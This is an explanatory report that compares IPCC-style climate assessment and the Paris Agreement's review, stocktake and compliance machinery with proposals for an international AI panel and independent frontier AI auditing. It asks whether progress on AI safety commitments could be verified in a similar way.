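# Climate-style international assessment applied to AI: can progress on shared safety goals be audited?

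## What is a climate-style assessment, and how does it differ from an audit?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of 195 governments that reports on the state of climate science. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988, and it has completed six rounds of reports. Its unpaid authors read what other scientists have published, judge how good the evidence is and set out what it supports. The IPCC does no research of its own. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* lists other fields that have taken an interest in this arrangement. Governments have already built a similar body for biodiversity, and researchers or negotiators have looked to the IPCC as a model for chemicals, antimicrobial resistance and digital technology.

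In October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) called for doing the same for artificial intelligence. It proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would tell governments what AI systems can do and what is likely to come next. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote the essay with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles for the panel. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was one of its seven authors.

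The climate example is appealing for several reasons. AI products cross borders, so national rules address only part of the problem. The science is also in dispute. In the expert surveys behind *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates of when AI would reach a given level of performance differed by decades or even centuries. Many governments have few experts of their own who could judge such a dispute. The same article reports that 42% of people with AI doctorates stayed in academia in 2011, but by 2022 fewer than 20% did, and more than 70% went to industry.

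Better information would help with all of this, but whether a company or government has kept its AI safety promises is a separate question. The phrase "IPCC for AI" tends to blur the difference between providing information and checking whether promises were kept.

### Three different jobs

An assessment is a structured expert judgement of what the existing evidence shows. A review is a recurring comparison of what parties report doing with what they promised. An audit is an examination by someone independent of the party, who applies stated criteria and has access to the underlying evidence.

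A climate assessment establishes how much warming a given quantity of emissions causes, and its findings don't depend on what any country has promised. If a country had promised to cut its emissions by a third, a review would compare the emissions figure it reports with that promise. An audit would have an outsider check the fuel-sales records and power-station logs behind the figure.

Suleyman and his co-authors wanted an assessment. They described their panel as, initially, "a purely fact-finding exercise", and advised against giving it any regulatory or policymaking authority. But in the October essay, Suleyman and Schmidt also wanted to know which models exist, what their technical specifications are, and who is deploying them where, which is more than an IPCC report could answer. Climate scientists publish most of what the IPCC needs, whereas much of this information about AI is in company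 files, so a panel seeking it would have to gather new facts from the firms. If companies refused full access, the essay proposed compiling whatever is public.

### How the IPCC began, and what it leaves to others

The IPCC grew out of two meetings in Villach, Austria. In October 1980, three international organisations brought together physicists, chemists, meteorologists and geographers who had been studying climate change within their own disciplines. The International Science Council, whose predecessor was one of the organisers, quotes Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer, who remembered it as the time when "the scientists convinced themselves that this was serious". Few people outside the meeting heard about it. Participants at the second meeting, in 1985, had a much fuller study to discuss. They concluded that all the greenhouse gases together could have the same effect as doubling carbon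 dioxide before the middle of the twenty-first century, and they asked scientists and policymakers to start working together.

The three organisations then set up an advisory group of six experts, two from each. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in an academic study of the IPCC, collects objections from those years that concerned standing more than science. One observer likened the six to private consultants. The US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who later became the IPCC's first chair, told a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially poorer ones, did not trust an assessment unless their own experts and officials had taken part. The United States, whose own agencies disagreed about climate change, proposed an "intergovernmental mechanism" as a compromise. It probably also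 wanted more control over any discussion of policy. The new panel's members were therefore states, and scientists were nominated to work for it.

At first the IPCC did more than assess. According to its own history, the UN General Assembly asked it in 1988 to cover possible response strategies and elements of a future climate treaty. One of its three working groups, under an American chair, became a forum for early bargaining. In 1990 governments moved the talks to a separate committee, which produced the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) two years later. Hughes finds that the IPCC's leaders have since tried to keep its role of providing knowledge separate from the treaty bodies' negotiations over the response.

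The IPCC (2010) describes its side of that boundary as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its reports can set out how emissions would have to fall for warming to stop at 1.5°C, and what the available ways of cutting them would cost, but governments decide whether to aim for 1.5°C and who should cut first. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For the 2001 report, IPCC authors drew a diagram that used deeper colours to show worse harm as temperatures rose. A reviewer for the US government objected that the diagram came too close to prescription, because it implied that the evidence was good enough to judge how much warming is dangerous.

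The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 1998) define its task as "to assess" the information relevant to climate risk. Its role does not involve checking up on anyone. The principles also call review an essential part of the process, but this review consists of experts and governments commenting on draft reports.

Climate treaties, rather than the IPCC, provide the process for checking countries' promises. Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, which governments adopted in 2015, each country sets its own climate pledge, reports on its emissions and progress, and submits to a review by outside experts. Every five years, governments also take stock of their collective progress. The IPCC contributes the science and the accounting rules, because Article 13 requires countries to compile their emissions inventories with methods that the IPCC has accepted.

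### What an audit adds

The usual definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) describe a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. The current edition (2026) keeps independence and an evidence-based approach among the principles of auditing. Under ISO's broad use of the word, an organisation can audit itself, a customer can audit a supplier, and an independent body can audit on behalf of a regulator or to certify that a firm meets a standard. A company's audit of itself does little for someone who doubts the company's word, so the argument about AI audits is mostly about independent ones.

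The technical expert review under the Paris Agreement is the closest thing to an audit in the climate system. Reviewers follow common guidelines and assess how far a country has achieved its pledge. But Article 13 requires the framework they work within to be "non-intrusive" and to respect national sovereignty, and they work from what the country itself submits, whereas an auditor would also expect to see the underlying records.

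### The vocabulary of AI safety

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. Under this definition, an unchanged model can lose the label as other models improve.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and developers run evaluations both before and after release. A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of these tests, such as a collection of mathematics problems that each new model attempts, so that anyone can compare the scores. Many evaluations are less structured. For example, specialists may work without a set list of questions and spend days trying to coax a model into giving dangerous instructions.

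A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Typically, the developer promises to add specified protections if evaluations show that a model has crossed a specified threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. It also reports that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. In both safety frameworks and national climate pledges, the party making the promise also writes its terms, which matters for any review.

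"Assessment" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures the properties of AI systems and their developers or confirms a claim about them, so they count an audit as one kind of assessment. In climate policy, the word means a survey of existing evidence. The report by Bengio and colleagues is an assessment in the climate sense because its writers synthesise research and make no specific policy recommendations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the annual reports that governments have requested from the UN's new scientific panel on AI must also synthesise existing research, so they are assessments in the climate sense too.

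In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, independent examiners would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". For example, they might verify how much computing power went into training a model. A scientific assessment panel could read everything published and still be unable to confirm that number if the company hasn't released the evidence.

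### What a review of progress requires

Any review of progress needs a goal, an indicator, a trusted source of data and a consequence.

The goal must be specific enough that someone could clearly fail to meet it. "Make AI safe" is too vague. A promise to evaluate every frontier model before release for its ability to help build a biological weapon is specific enough, because an outsider could identify a release that broke the promise.

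An indicator measures progress towards the goal. For climate pledges, it is usually tonnes of greenhouse gas. For the promise about biological weapons, it could be the share of releases that came after a completed evaluation. That would be a process indicator, which measures whether the agreed action took place. An outcome indicator would measure whether the risk of an attack has fallen. Climate reviewers have an advantage here because lower emissions themselves slow warming, while a completed evaluation lowers risk only if somebody acts on the result.

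People other than the reporting party must have reason to trust the source of the data. Countries report on themselves under the Paris Agreement, and confidence in their figures depends on common methods and outside experts. AI developers commonly run their own evaluations and have a large say in what becomes public. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "grading their own homework", and note that even when a developer gives outsiders access, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings.

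Finally, the finding must have consequences, though they need not be penalties. Article 15 of the Paris Agreement requires its compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the five-yearly stocktake mainly serves to inform countries as they update their pledges. A government that falls short faces pressure from others but no fine. Brundage and colleagues think AI companies will need strong incentives to comply with whatever standards auditors apply. They propose, among other things, that governments include audit requirements in public procurement, so that a developer that refused an audit could lose the state as a customer.

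## How does the climate system check progress, step by step?

The IPCC has completed a round of reports every five to nine years, while the Paris Agreement requires most countries to report on their own climate action every two years. Both kinds of report inform the global stocktake, which takes place every five years.

### How scientists write an IPCC report

A cycle begins when governments agree to produce another assessment. According to *New Assessment Cycle*, a book chapter on how the panel works, they then elect a bureau, the group of experts who will oversee the work. Invited experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments approve it. Under IPCC procedures (2013), governments can nominate people for the meeting, but the bureau chooses among them. Approving the outline gives governments early influence over the content, because the finished report has to conform to it.

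The secretariat then asks governments and accredited organisations to nominate authors. In practice, the nomination period lasts roughly three months, according to *Order of Scientific Assessment*. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and ways of cutting emissions. Each group's bureau selects its own authors and may add experts who were not nominated but whose publications it knows. Each author team should reflect the range of scientific views and include both newcomers and people who have done the job before. Normally, at least two members come from developing countries.

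IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed research, but the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* notes that government and industry reports can also be crucial, and that authors who use them have extra responsibility for checking their quality. Where experts disagree and more than one view has significant support, authors must describe the competing views and the arguments for them.

Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. They volunteer, and the IPCC accepts those with relevant expertise. Governments and experts then both review a revised draft for at least eight weeks, and each government submits a single set of comments. The authors must consider every comment but don't have to accept it. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who oversee how the authors respond and may not write or review that chapter themselves. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the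 drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can look up which government asked for a change and whether the authors made it.

### Line-by-line approval

A full volume can run to more than two thousand pages, so most officials rely on its Summary for Policymakers. Governments "accept" the chapters, agreeing that they are comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each sentence, but they "approve" the summary only after delegates have discussed and agreed on every line. At the end of a cycle, the IPCC also produces a synthesis report covering all the volumes. The IPCC gives governments five to seven working days to review that report's summary of five to ten pages and, section by section, its longer text of 30 to 50 pages.

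Delegates may not use the session to change the scientific findings. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, and the senior authors advise on whether proposed wording meets that requirement. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, which are marked on the cover as accepted by governments but "not approved in detail". After the session, however, authors may alter a chapter to keep it consistent with the approved summary, as long as they list the changes in writing.

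These rules make it hard for a government to insert a claim that the chapters don't support. They protect less against omission, since a summary can leave out an awkward finding and still be consistent with the report.

### How the IPCC expresses certainty

Hundreds of authors need to mean the same thing by a word such as "likely". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a common vocabulary with two scales, confidence and likelihood.

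Authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately judge the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They then use both judgements to rate their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. This rating is a qualitative judgement of how well founded the finding is and, under the guidance, should not be read as a probability.

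Likelihood does express a probability. Authors can derive it from statistics, from climate models or from a structured survey of expert opinion.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". If a report finds that the sea at some port will "likely" rise by 20 to 40 centimetres, there could be a one-in-three chance of a rise outside that range. An engineer designing a sea wall would care most about that chance, so the guidance encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

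How precise a statement can be depends on what scientists know. If a process is poorly understood or can't be measured, authors should describe only the evidence and agreement, without a confidence level. If scientists know whether a quantity will rise or fall but not by how much, authors can often add a confidence level. They should give a probability for an event only when they have high or very high confidence in the underlying analysis. "About as likely as not" states a probability, so authors shouldn't use it to mean that nobody knows.

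To guard against groupthink, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the team discusses it. The chapter must include a "traceable account" of how the team weighed the evidence. An outsider can follow that reasoning but can't recalculate the confidence level, because the guidance accepts that the same evidence and agreement can support different levels.

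### The national pledge

The Paris process starts with each country's climate pledge. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement (UNFCCC) requires each country to communicate a new pledge every five years, make each one more ambitious than the last, and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" its target. Lawyers usually read this to mean that a country must try to meet its target but does not break the treaty merely by missing it. The legal scholars Ibrahim, Maljean-Dubois and Owley (2021) describe the reporting requirements as the agreement's main mandatory elements.

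Countries have wide freedom over the form of a pledge. Some promise an absolute cut in emissions, and others promise lower emissions per unit of economic output or a cut from a projected future level. Each country also selects the indicators that will track its progress, under rules that governments adopted in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). The indicators may be qualitative, or may measure something other than greenhouse gases, such as hectares of reforestation.

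### The greenhouse gas inventory

An inventory is a national account of the greenhouse gases that human activity releases and removes. Very little of it comes from measuring gas as it leaves a chimney. For most sources, the national inventory agency estimates emissions with a simple formula:

**emissions = activity × emission factor**

Activity is the yearly amount of whatever causes the emissions, such as the tonnes of coal power stations burned or the number of cattle on farms. The emission factor is the amount of gas each unit of activity typically releases. For example, burning a tonne of coal that is about 65% carbon by weight produces roughly 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), because each carbon atom combines with two heavier oxygen atoms from the air.

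To add different gases together, the agency converts them to CO2-equivalent by multiplying the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which compares the warming effect of a tonne of that gas with that of a tonne of CO2. The UNFCCC rules prescribe the 100-year values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, unless governments agree on newer ones. The report's value for methane is 28 over 100 years but 84 over 20 years, because methane leaves the atmosphere much faster than CO2. Both values are equally correct, but inventories are comparable only if everyone uses the same one.

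A hypothetical country burns 10 million tonnes (Mt) of coal in a year. Each tonne emits 2.4 tonnes of CO2, which makes 24 Mt. The country's mines, farms and landfills also release 1 Mt of methane, which counts as 28 Mt of CO2-equivalent, so its total is 52 Mt. If it emitted 60 Mt in its baseline year and pledged to cut that by 30%, its target is 42 Mt, and its total is 10 Mt above that.

Whether the country met its target depends on what it promised. If it had pledged to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 30%, and its economy had grown by about 24% since the baseline year, 52 Mt would have met the target.

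The check also depends on how accurate the estimates are. Fuel statistics are usually reliable, but methane from leaking pipes or rotting waste is much harder to estimate. An error of 25% in the country's methane figure would move its total by 7 Mt. With the baseline held fixed, the true gap could then be anywhere from 3 to 17 Mt. The rules therefore require countries to estimate the uncertainty of their figures, though developing countries that lack the data may discuss it in words instead.

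Other rules make it harder for countries to understate their emissions. Countries must use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, which offer methods at several levels of detail, called tiers. Tier 1 uses default emission factors, while higher tiers use national data or models. Countries should make every effort to use the recommended tier for their largest sources. If a country changes its method, it must also recalculate earlier years, so that the change doesn't look like a fall in emissions. The series normally goes back to 1990. A country may leave out only very small sources, which for the invented country would mean those below 0.05% of its total, or 26,000 tonnes. However, countries list fuel for international flights and shipping separately, outside their national totals.

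Each country first checks its own inventory. Its agency must run quality-control procedures, and should ask experts who did not compile the figures to review them. It should also calculate CO2 from fuel a second way, using how much fuel the country produced, imported and exported instead of how much each sector burned. If the two results differ widely, there is probably a mistake. But both calculations rely on statistics from the same government.

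### The biennial report and the expert review

Every two years, each country submits a biennial transparency report with its inventory and an account of progress on its pledge. The first reports were due by the end of 2024. The country compares its chosen indicators with their starting values and, when the pledge period ends, makes its own assessment of whether it met the target. The least developed countries and small island states may decide what to submit and when. Other developing countries that lack the capacity to follow particular rules can claim flexibility, for instance by reporting three gases instead of seven.

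The UNFCCC secretariat then assembles a technical expert review team from a roster. Governments nominate most of the experts on the roster, but reviewers serve as individuals and must first complete a training programme. Each team has two leaders, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the same team can't review a country twice in a row.

Some reviews are entirely remote. In others, the review team visits the country with its consent. The team should visit for a country's first report and for the report that covers the end of a pledge, though developing countries that need flexibility can choose a remote review instead. The team sends preliminary questions at least four weeks before the main review week, and the country should make every reasonable effort to answer within two weeks. The team drafts its report within two months of the review week. The country normally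 has a month to comment, after which the team completes the final version and the secretariat publishes it. The team issues a "recommendation" if the country has broken a binding reporting rule and an "encouragement" if it has neglected an optional one.

The UNFCCC rules bar reviewers from making political judgements and from reviewing whether a pledge is adequate, whether its indicators are appropriate, or whether the country's domestic policies are sufficient. If a developing country claims flexibility, reviewers may not question whether it needs it. They may see information that a country marks as confidential, but they may not publish it.

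For the invented country, the reviewers could point out that it had not documented its coal emission factor, or that it had estimated methane with a cruder method than the guidelines recommend. They could compare its 52 Mt with the 42 Mt it had promised. They could not object that a 30% cut was too small, or that closing a particular mine would have been an easy way to meet the target.

The findings also arrive late. The newest data in an inventory can be two years old when the country submits it, and the review can take another 12 months, so a published review may describe emissions from three years earlier.

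### Questions from other governments

After the expert review, other governments question each country about its report, in what the agreement calls a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". They can submit written questions through an online platform that opens three months before a meeting, and the country must make its best efforts to reply at least a month before the meeting. It may decline to answer late questions, and may say that it considers a question out of scope. At the meeting, the country gives a presentation and takes further questions while registered observers watch, and the public can follow online.

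The secretariat publishes the questions, the answers, a recording and a "procedural summary", but nobody issues a verdict. A government that dislikes an answer can only ask again or complain in public. If a country's report is more than 12 months late, the secretariat arranges for it to take part in the session anyway.

These procedures are so new that governments have not yet revised them. *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), from the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American policy organisation, describes the reporting rules as the backbone of the system and notes that their first official review must take place by 2028. That review should draw on experience from the reports, the expert reviews and the questioning sessions.

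### The global stocktake

Under Article 14, governments assess the world's collective progress in a global stocktake, which they first held in 2023. For each stocktake, they use national reports, the secretariat's syntheses of those reports and the IPCC's findings to compare collective progress with the agreement's goals, which include holding warming well below 2°C. The stocktake does not rank or grade individual countries, so the invented country's 10 Mt shortfall would only be counted as part of the global total.

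Governments can influence the stocktake through the timing of scientific reports. The second stocktake is due to conclude at a climate summit in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) recounts that a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row at which governments failed to agree on when to publish the next three IPCC reports. One group wants all three published in time for the stocktake. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions after it.

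Both camps have reasonable arguments. Without the new reports, the stocktake would have to rely on older assessments. But the authors started work only after they were selected in August 2025, and Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, writes that a 2028 deadline would compress the schedule to an unprecedented degree. Bomzan also lists the four timetables still under consideration at Addis Ababa. Under all four, at most the first report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and even the faster options would deliver the other two only in time for the final political negotiations.

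In early December governments agreed a budget that lets the IPCC's work continue in 2027, but they postponed the decision on the timetable for its seventh assessment (AR7) until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had told Carbon Brief in April that publishing all the AR7 reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If Skea was right, the second stocktake will conclude without the full set of reports.

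### The compliance committee

Governments elect the 12 members of the Article 15 committee, with a balance among world regions, according to the UNFCCC. At least ten members must be present for a decision. Under the UNFCCC decision on the committee, members try to reach consensus and, as a last resort, can decide by a three-quarters vote, which means eight votes if ten members vote.

The committee can act without waiting for a complaint. According to the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, the committee takes up a case when a country has not communicated or maintained a pledge. It can also do so when a country fails to submit a mandatory report. Missing a target does not trigger a case. If the invented country reports on time and admits that it emitted 52 Mt instead of 42, the committee has no reason to open a case, but it could open one if the country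 met its target and never sent in a report.

Even then, the committee cannot punish a country. It can only talk to the government, help it find support, recommend a plan of action or publish a finding of fact. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that Article 15 lacks enforcement power and relies on countries' good behaviour. That is fair as a description of the committee's powers, but its design also reflects a choice to bind countries more firmly to reporting than to results.

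### Checking inventories against the atmosphere

Everything so far relies on figures that countries supply, but measurements of the atmosphere provide evidence that no government controls. Ground stations, aircraft and satellites measure the concentration of a gas in many places. Scientists then use weather data to work out where the air came from, and find the pattern of emissions that best explains the measurements. They can compare the result of this calculation, called an inversion, with the official inventory.

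Suppose the invented country overlooked methane leaks of 0.5 Mt (14 Mt CO2-equivalent) in both its baseline year and the current year. Its true emissions fell from 74 Mt to 66 Mt, a cut of 11% instead of the 13% it reported, and the gap to its 30% target is about 14 Mt instead of 10 Mt. A reviewer who had only the country's own documents might never notice the omission. Well-placed instruments could detect more methane in the air than the emissions listed in the inventory would produce.

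Checking reported emissions against measurements of the air works best for industrial gases that have no natural source. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, were rising, even though countries had reported almost no production for years. In 2019 researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. CFC-11 comes under a different treaty, the Montreal Protocol, but the case shows that measurements can expose a source missing from official figures.

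Methane emissions are harder to check because wetlands also release methane, but satellites can often detect a large leak from a single site. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues combined measurements from American oil and gas facilities and estimated that the industry's methane emissions were about 60% higher than in the official US inventory.

CO2 is the hardest of the main gases to check country by country. Plants and soils absorb and release far more of it each year than burning fuel releases, so the signal from power stations and cars is small against a large, shifting background. Scientists can partly separate the two because fossil fuels are so old that they no longer contain carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon found in living plants. For most countries, though, fuel statistics give a more precise figure for fossil CO2 than air measurements do. Inversions also tend to start from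 the reported inventory and adjust it to fit the measurements. Where a region has few instruments, the result stays close to what the government reported, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the report is accurate.

The Paris rules do not require countries to check their emissions inventories against atmospheric measurements. The IPCC added advice on these checks to its inventory guidelines in 2019, and a few countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, publish comparisons alongside their inventories. If the two don't match, a country normally rechecks its emission factors, but the mismatch alone would not prove that it had broken a pledge.

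Even perfect measurements could not always show whether a country had met its pledge. The Paris Agreement lets countries trade emission reductions. Under the UNFCCC accounting rules, the buyer subtracts the purchased amount from its emissions balance and the seller adds the same amount to its own. The invented country could therefore buy 10 Mt of reductions abroad and report that it had met its 42 Mt target, while instruments above its territory still recorded 52 Mt.

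## What have climate assessments and reviews achieved?

Governments have agreed three main climate treaties since the IPCC published its first report in 1990: the climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Over the same period, the world's yearly greenhouse gas emissions have grown by more than half. We can't tell from this what the IPCC and the treaties have achieved, because governments might have signed the treaties without the IPCC, and emissions might have grown faster if there had been no treaties.

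### Did IPCC reports lead to the treaties?

In 1990 the IPCC was certain that human activity was raising greenhouse gas concentrations, but it expected unequivocal evidence of the effect on temperature to take a decade or more. In 1992 governments adopted the climate convention, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference in the climate system, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*. In its second report, in 1995, the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Industrialised countries accepted binding limits on their emissions for the first time in Kyoto in 1997.

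Political demand for action predated the IPCC's first report, although the order of events suggests that the report had some influence. In June 1988, months before the IPCC first met, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The 1992 convention contained no binding limit on emissions, mainly because the United States refused one. The first report probably made it harder for governments to reject a treaty, but it did not determine what terms they would accept.

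The link between assessment and the 1.5°C goal is even less direct. Small island states had campaigned for that limit since before the Copenhagen summit of 2009. Carbon Brief notes that the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013–14, often gets credit for informing the Paris temperature goals, but it covered very few scenarios that met 1.5°C. In Paris, governments adopted 1.5°C as something to pursue and then asked the IPCC to find out what it would involve, so the detailed assessment came after the goal. *Taking science by surprise*, a 2020 study by Jasmine Livingston and Markku Rummukainen, examines that request.

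The special report that resulted, published in October 2018, is the clearest example of an IPCC finding contributing to a national law. It found that holding warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by about 2050. A week later, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten the country's 2050 target. The advisers drew on the report and recommended net zero, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. Campaigners were also pressing for net zero, so the report was not the only cause, but each official step referred to the one before.

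Researchers who have compared many assessments find that such direct influence is unusual. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues concluded that assessments mostly work slowly, by changing how people understand a problem. Their influence depends on whether the intended users consider them relevant, scientifically credible and fair. This helps explain the IPCC's slow procedures, which give governments a reason to treat the findings as partly their own.

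This shared ownership was useful during the first global stocktake. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the workshops and challenged countries' arguments. He said they were able to "anchor the fact" that the world had not done enough.

### Review under Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol had a tougher review than the Paris Agreement has. Its compliance committee could suspend a country from carbon trading, and a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up each excess tonne with 1.3 tonnes in the next period. The committee suspended Greece in April 2008 after outside experts found problems with how the country compiled its emissions inventory. The suspension led Greece to repair its system, and it regained its trading rights that November.

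Canada was far above its emissions limit under the Kyoto Protocol, and in 2011 it announced that it would leave, which allowed it to avoid the penalty. The United States never ratified the protocol. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that fully took part in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their limits, nine of them by buying emission credits. Part of this success came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, which had cut emissions before the protocol existed. Developing countries had no limits, and global emissions continued to rise.

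The designers of the Paris Agreement chose wider participation over the penalties. Its first biennial transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. According to *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025), a paper from the German research organisation Öko-Institut, 86 countries and other parties filed on time, about 44% of the 195 then in the agreement. Three weeks later the total was 90, including 58 developing countries, according to UNFCCC's *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). By mid-April it had reached 101.

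The share of countries that reported on time understates the coverage, because some of the poorest and smallest countries had no fixed deadline and many of the countries that did not report emit little. The UNFCCC secretariat calculated in its *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) that the 101 reports covered about 75% of the world's 2020 emissions. Many governments needed help. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *CBIT-GSP supports 46 countries in first Biennial Transparency Report submissions* describes one support programme whose experts checked 27 drafts before governments filed them. Producing an inventory on a common template was itself progress for countries that had seldom compiled one before.

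Expert review has given outsiders less that they can use. Its findings concern gaps in data and documentation, and no Paris body can suspend a country as the Kyoto committee suspended Greece. Reviewers also can do little about a report that never arrives. In November 2026, nearly two years after the deadline for first reports, negotiators at the annual climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, were still drafting an appeal to countries that had not submitted one. The draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), also asked all countries to submit their second report on time, by 31 December.

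### What the first stocktake changed

The first global stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. Governments agreed that they were not collectively on track to meet the Paris Agreement's goals. Citing the IPCC, they recognised that emissions would have to fall 43% below 2019 levels by 2030, and 60% by 2035, to hold warming to 1.5°C. They called for the world to triple renewable energy capacity and double the rate of energy efficiency improvements by 2030. They also called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, which no earlier summit decision had done. But they did not say how much of this each country should do.

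The next national pledges were supposed to respond to those findings. They were due in February 2025, but only 60 parties had submitted one by the end of September, according to Global Issues' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). By November 2026, 163 had. The Antalya negotiators' draft welcomed a finding of "positive uptake" of the stocktake in the new pledges, but the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said the pledges had "barely moved the needle" on projected warming.

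These two findings are compatible because a country can endorse the renewable energy goal and describe its own solar programme in the language of the Dubai decision without promising deeper emissions cuts.

UNEP's annual emissions gap report compares the emissions expected under countries' pledges and policies with the levels needed to meet temperature goals. The 2026 edition put global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 ± 5.5 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2-equivalent. Pledges, if carried out in full, would cut that by 11–15% by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The cut would have to be 24% to stay below 2°C and 45% to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary overshoot, according to the executive summary, which the blog Desdemona Despair reprinted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Even if countries also met the pledges that depend on foreign support, emissions in 2035 would be 6 Gt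 too high for the 2°C goal and 16 Gt too high for the 1.5°C goal.

The 16 Gt figure is measured against an easier standard than earlier figures were. Until 2026, UNEP measured the gap against scenarios in which warming barely passed 1.5°C. It now considers those out of reach and uses one in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C. Against the old scenarios, the gap would have been 25 Gt. Someone who compared headline figures from different years could easily mistake the change in scenario for progress.

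Projections of warming this century are simpler to compare, although UNEP's methods also change from year to year.

| UNEP report | If countries fully meet their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The 2.6°C figure for 2026 comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. A year earlier, UNEP had warned that US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in the 2025 projection, and that another 0.1°C of the improvement came from a change of method.

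In the Antalya draft, negotiators present the longer record more favourably, contrasting expected warming of about 2.6°C with the more than 4°C that "some projections" showed before the Paris Agreement. That starting point is at the high end, since UNEP's estimate for the time of the agreement is 3–3.5°C. Expected warming has fallen considerably from either starting point.

Review can explain little of the fall in projected warming. When governments met in Dubai, they already projected warming of 2.1–2.8°C if countries met their pledges. The first stocktake had not yet ended, and the first transparency reports were a year away. Cheaper technology and national policy are more likely causes. UNEP finds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Subsidies in Germany and mass production in China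 had begun to make solar panels cheap well before 2015. Some governments may have pledged more because they expected scrutiny, but nobody has measured this effect.

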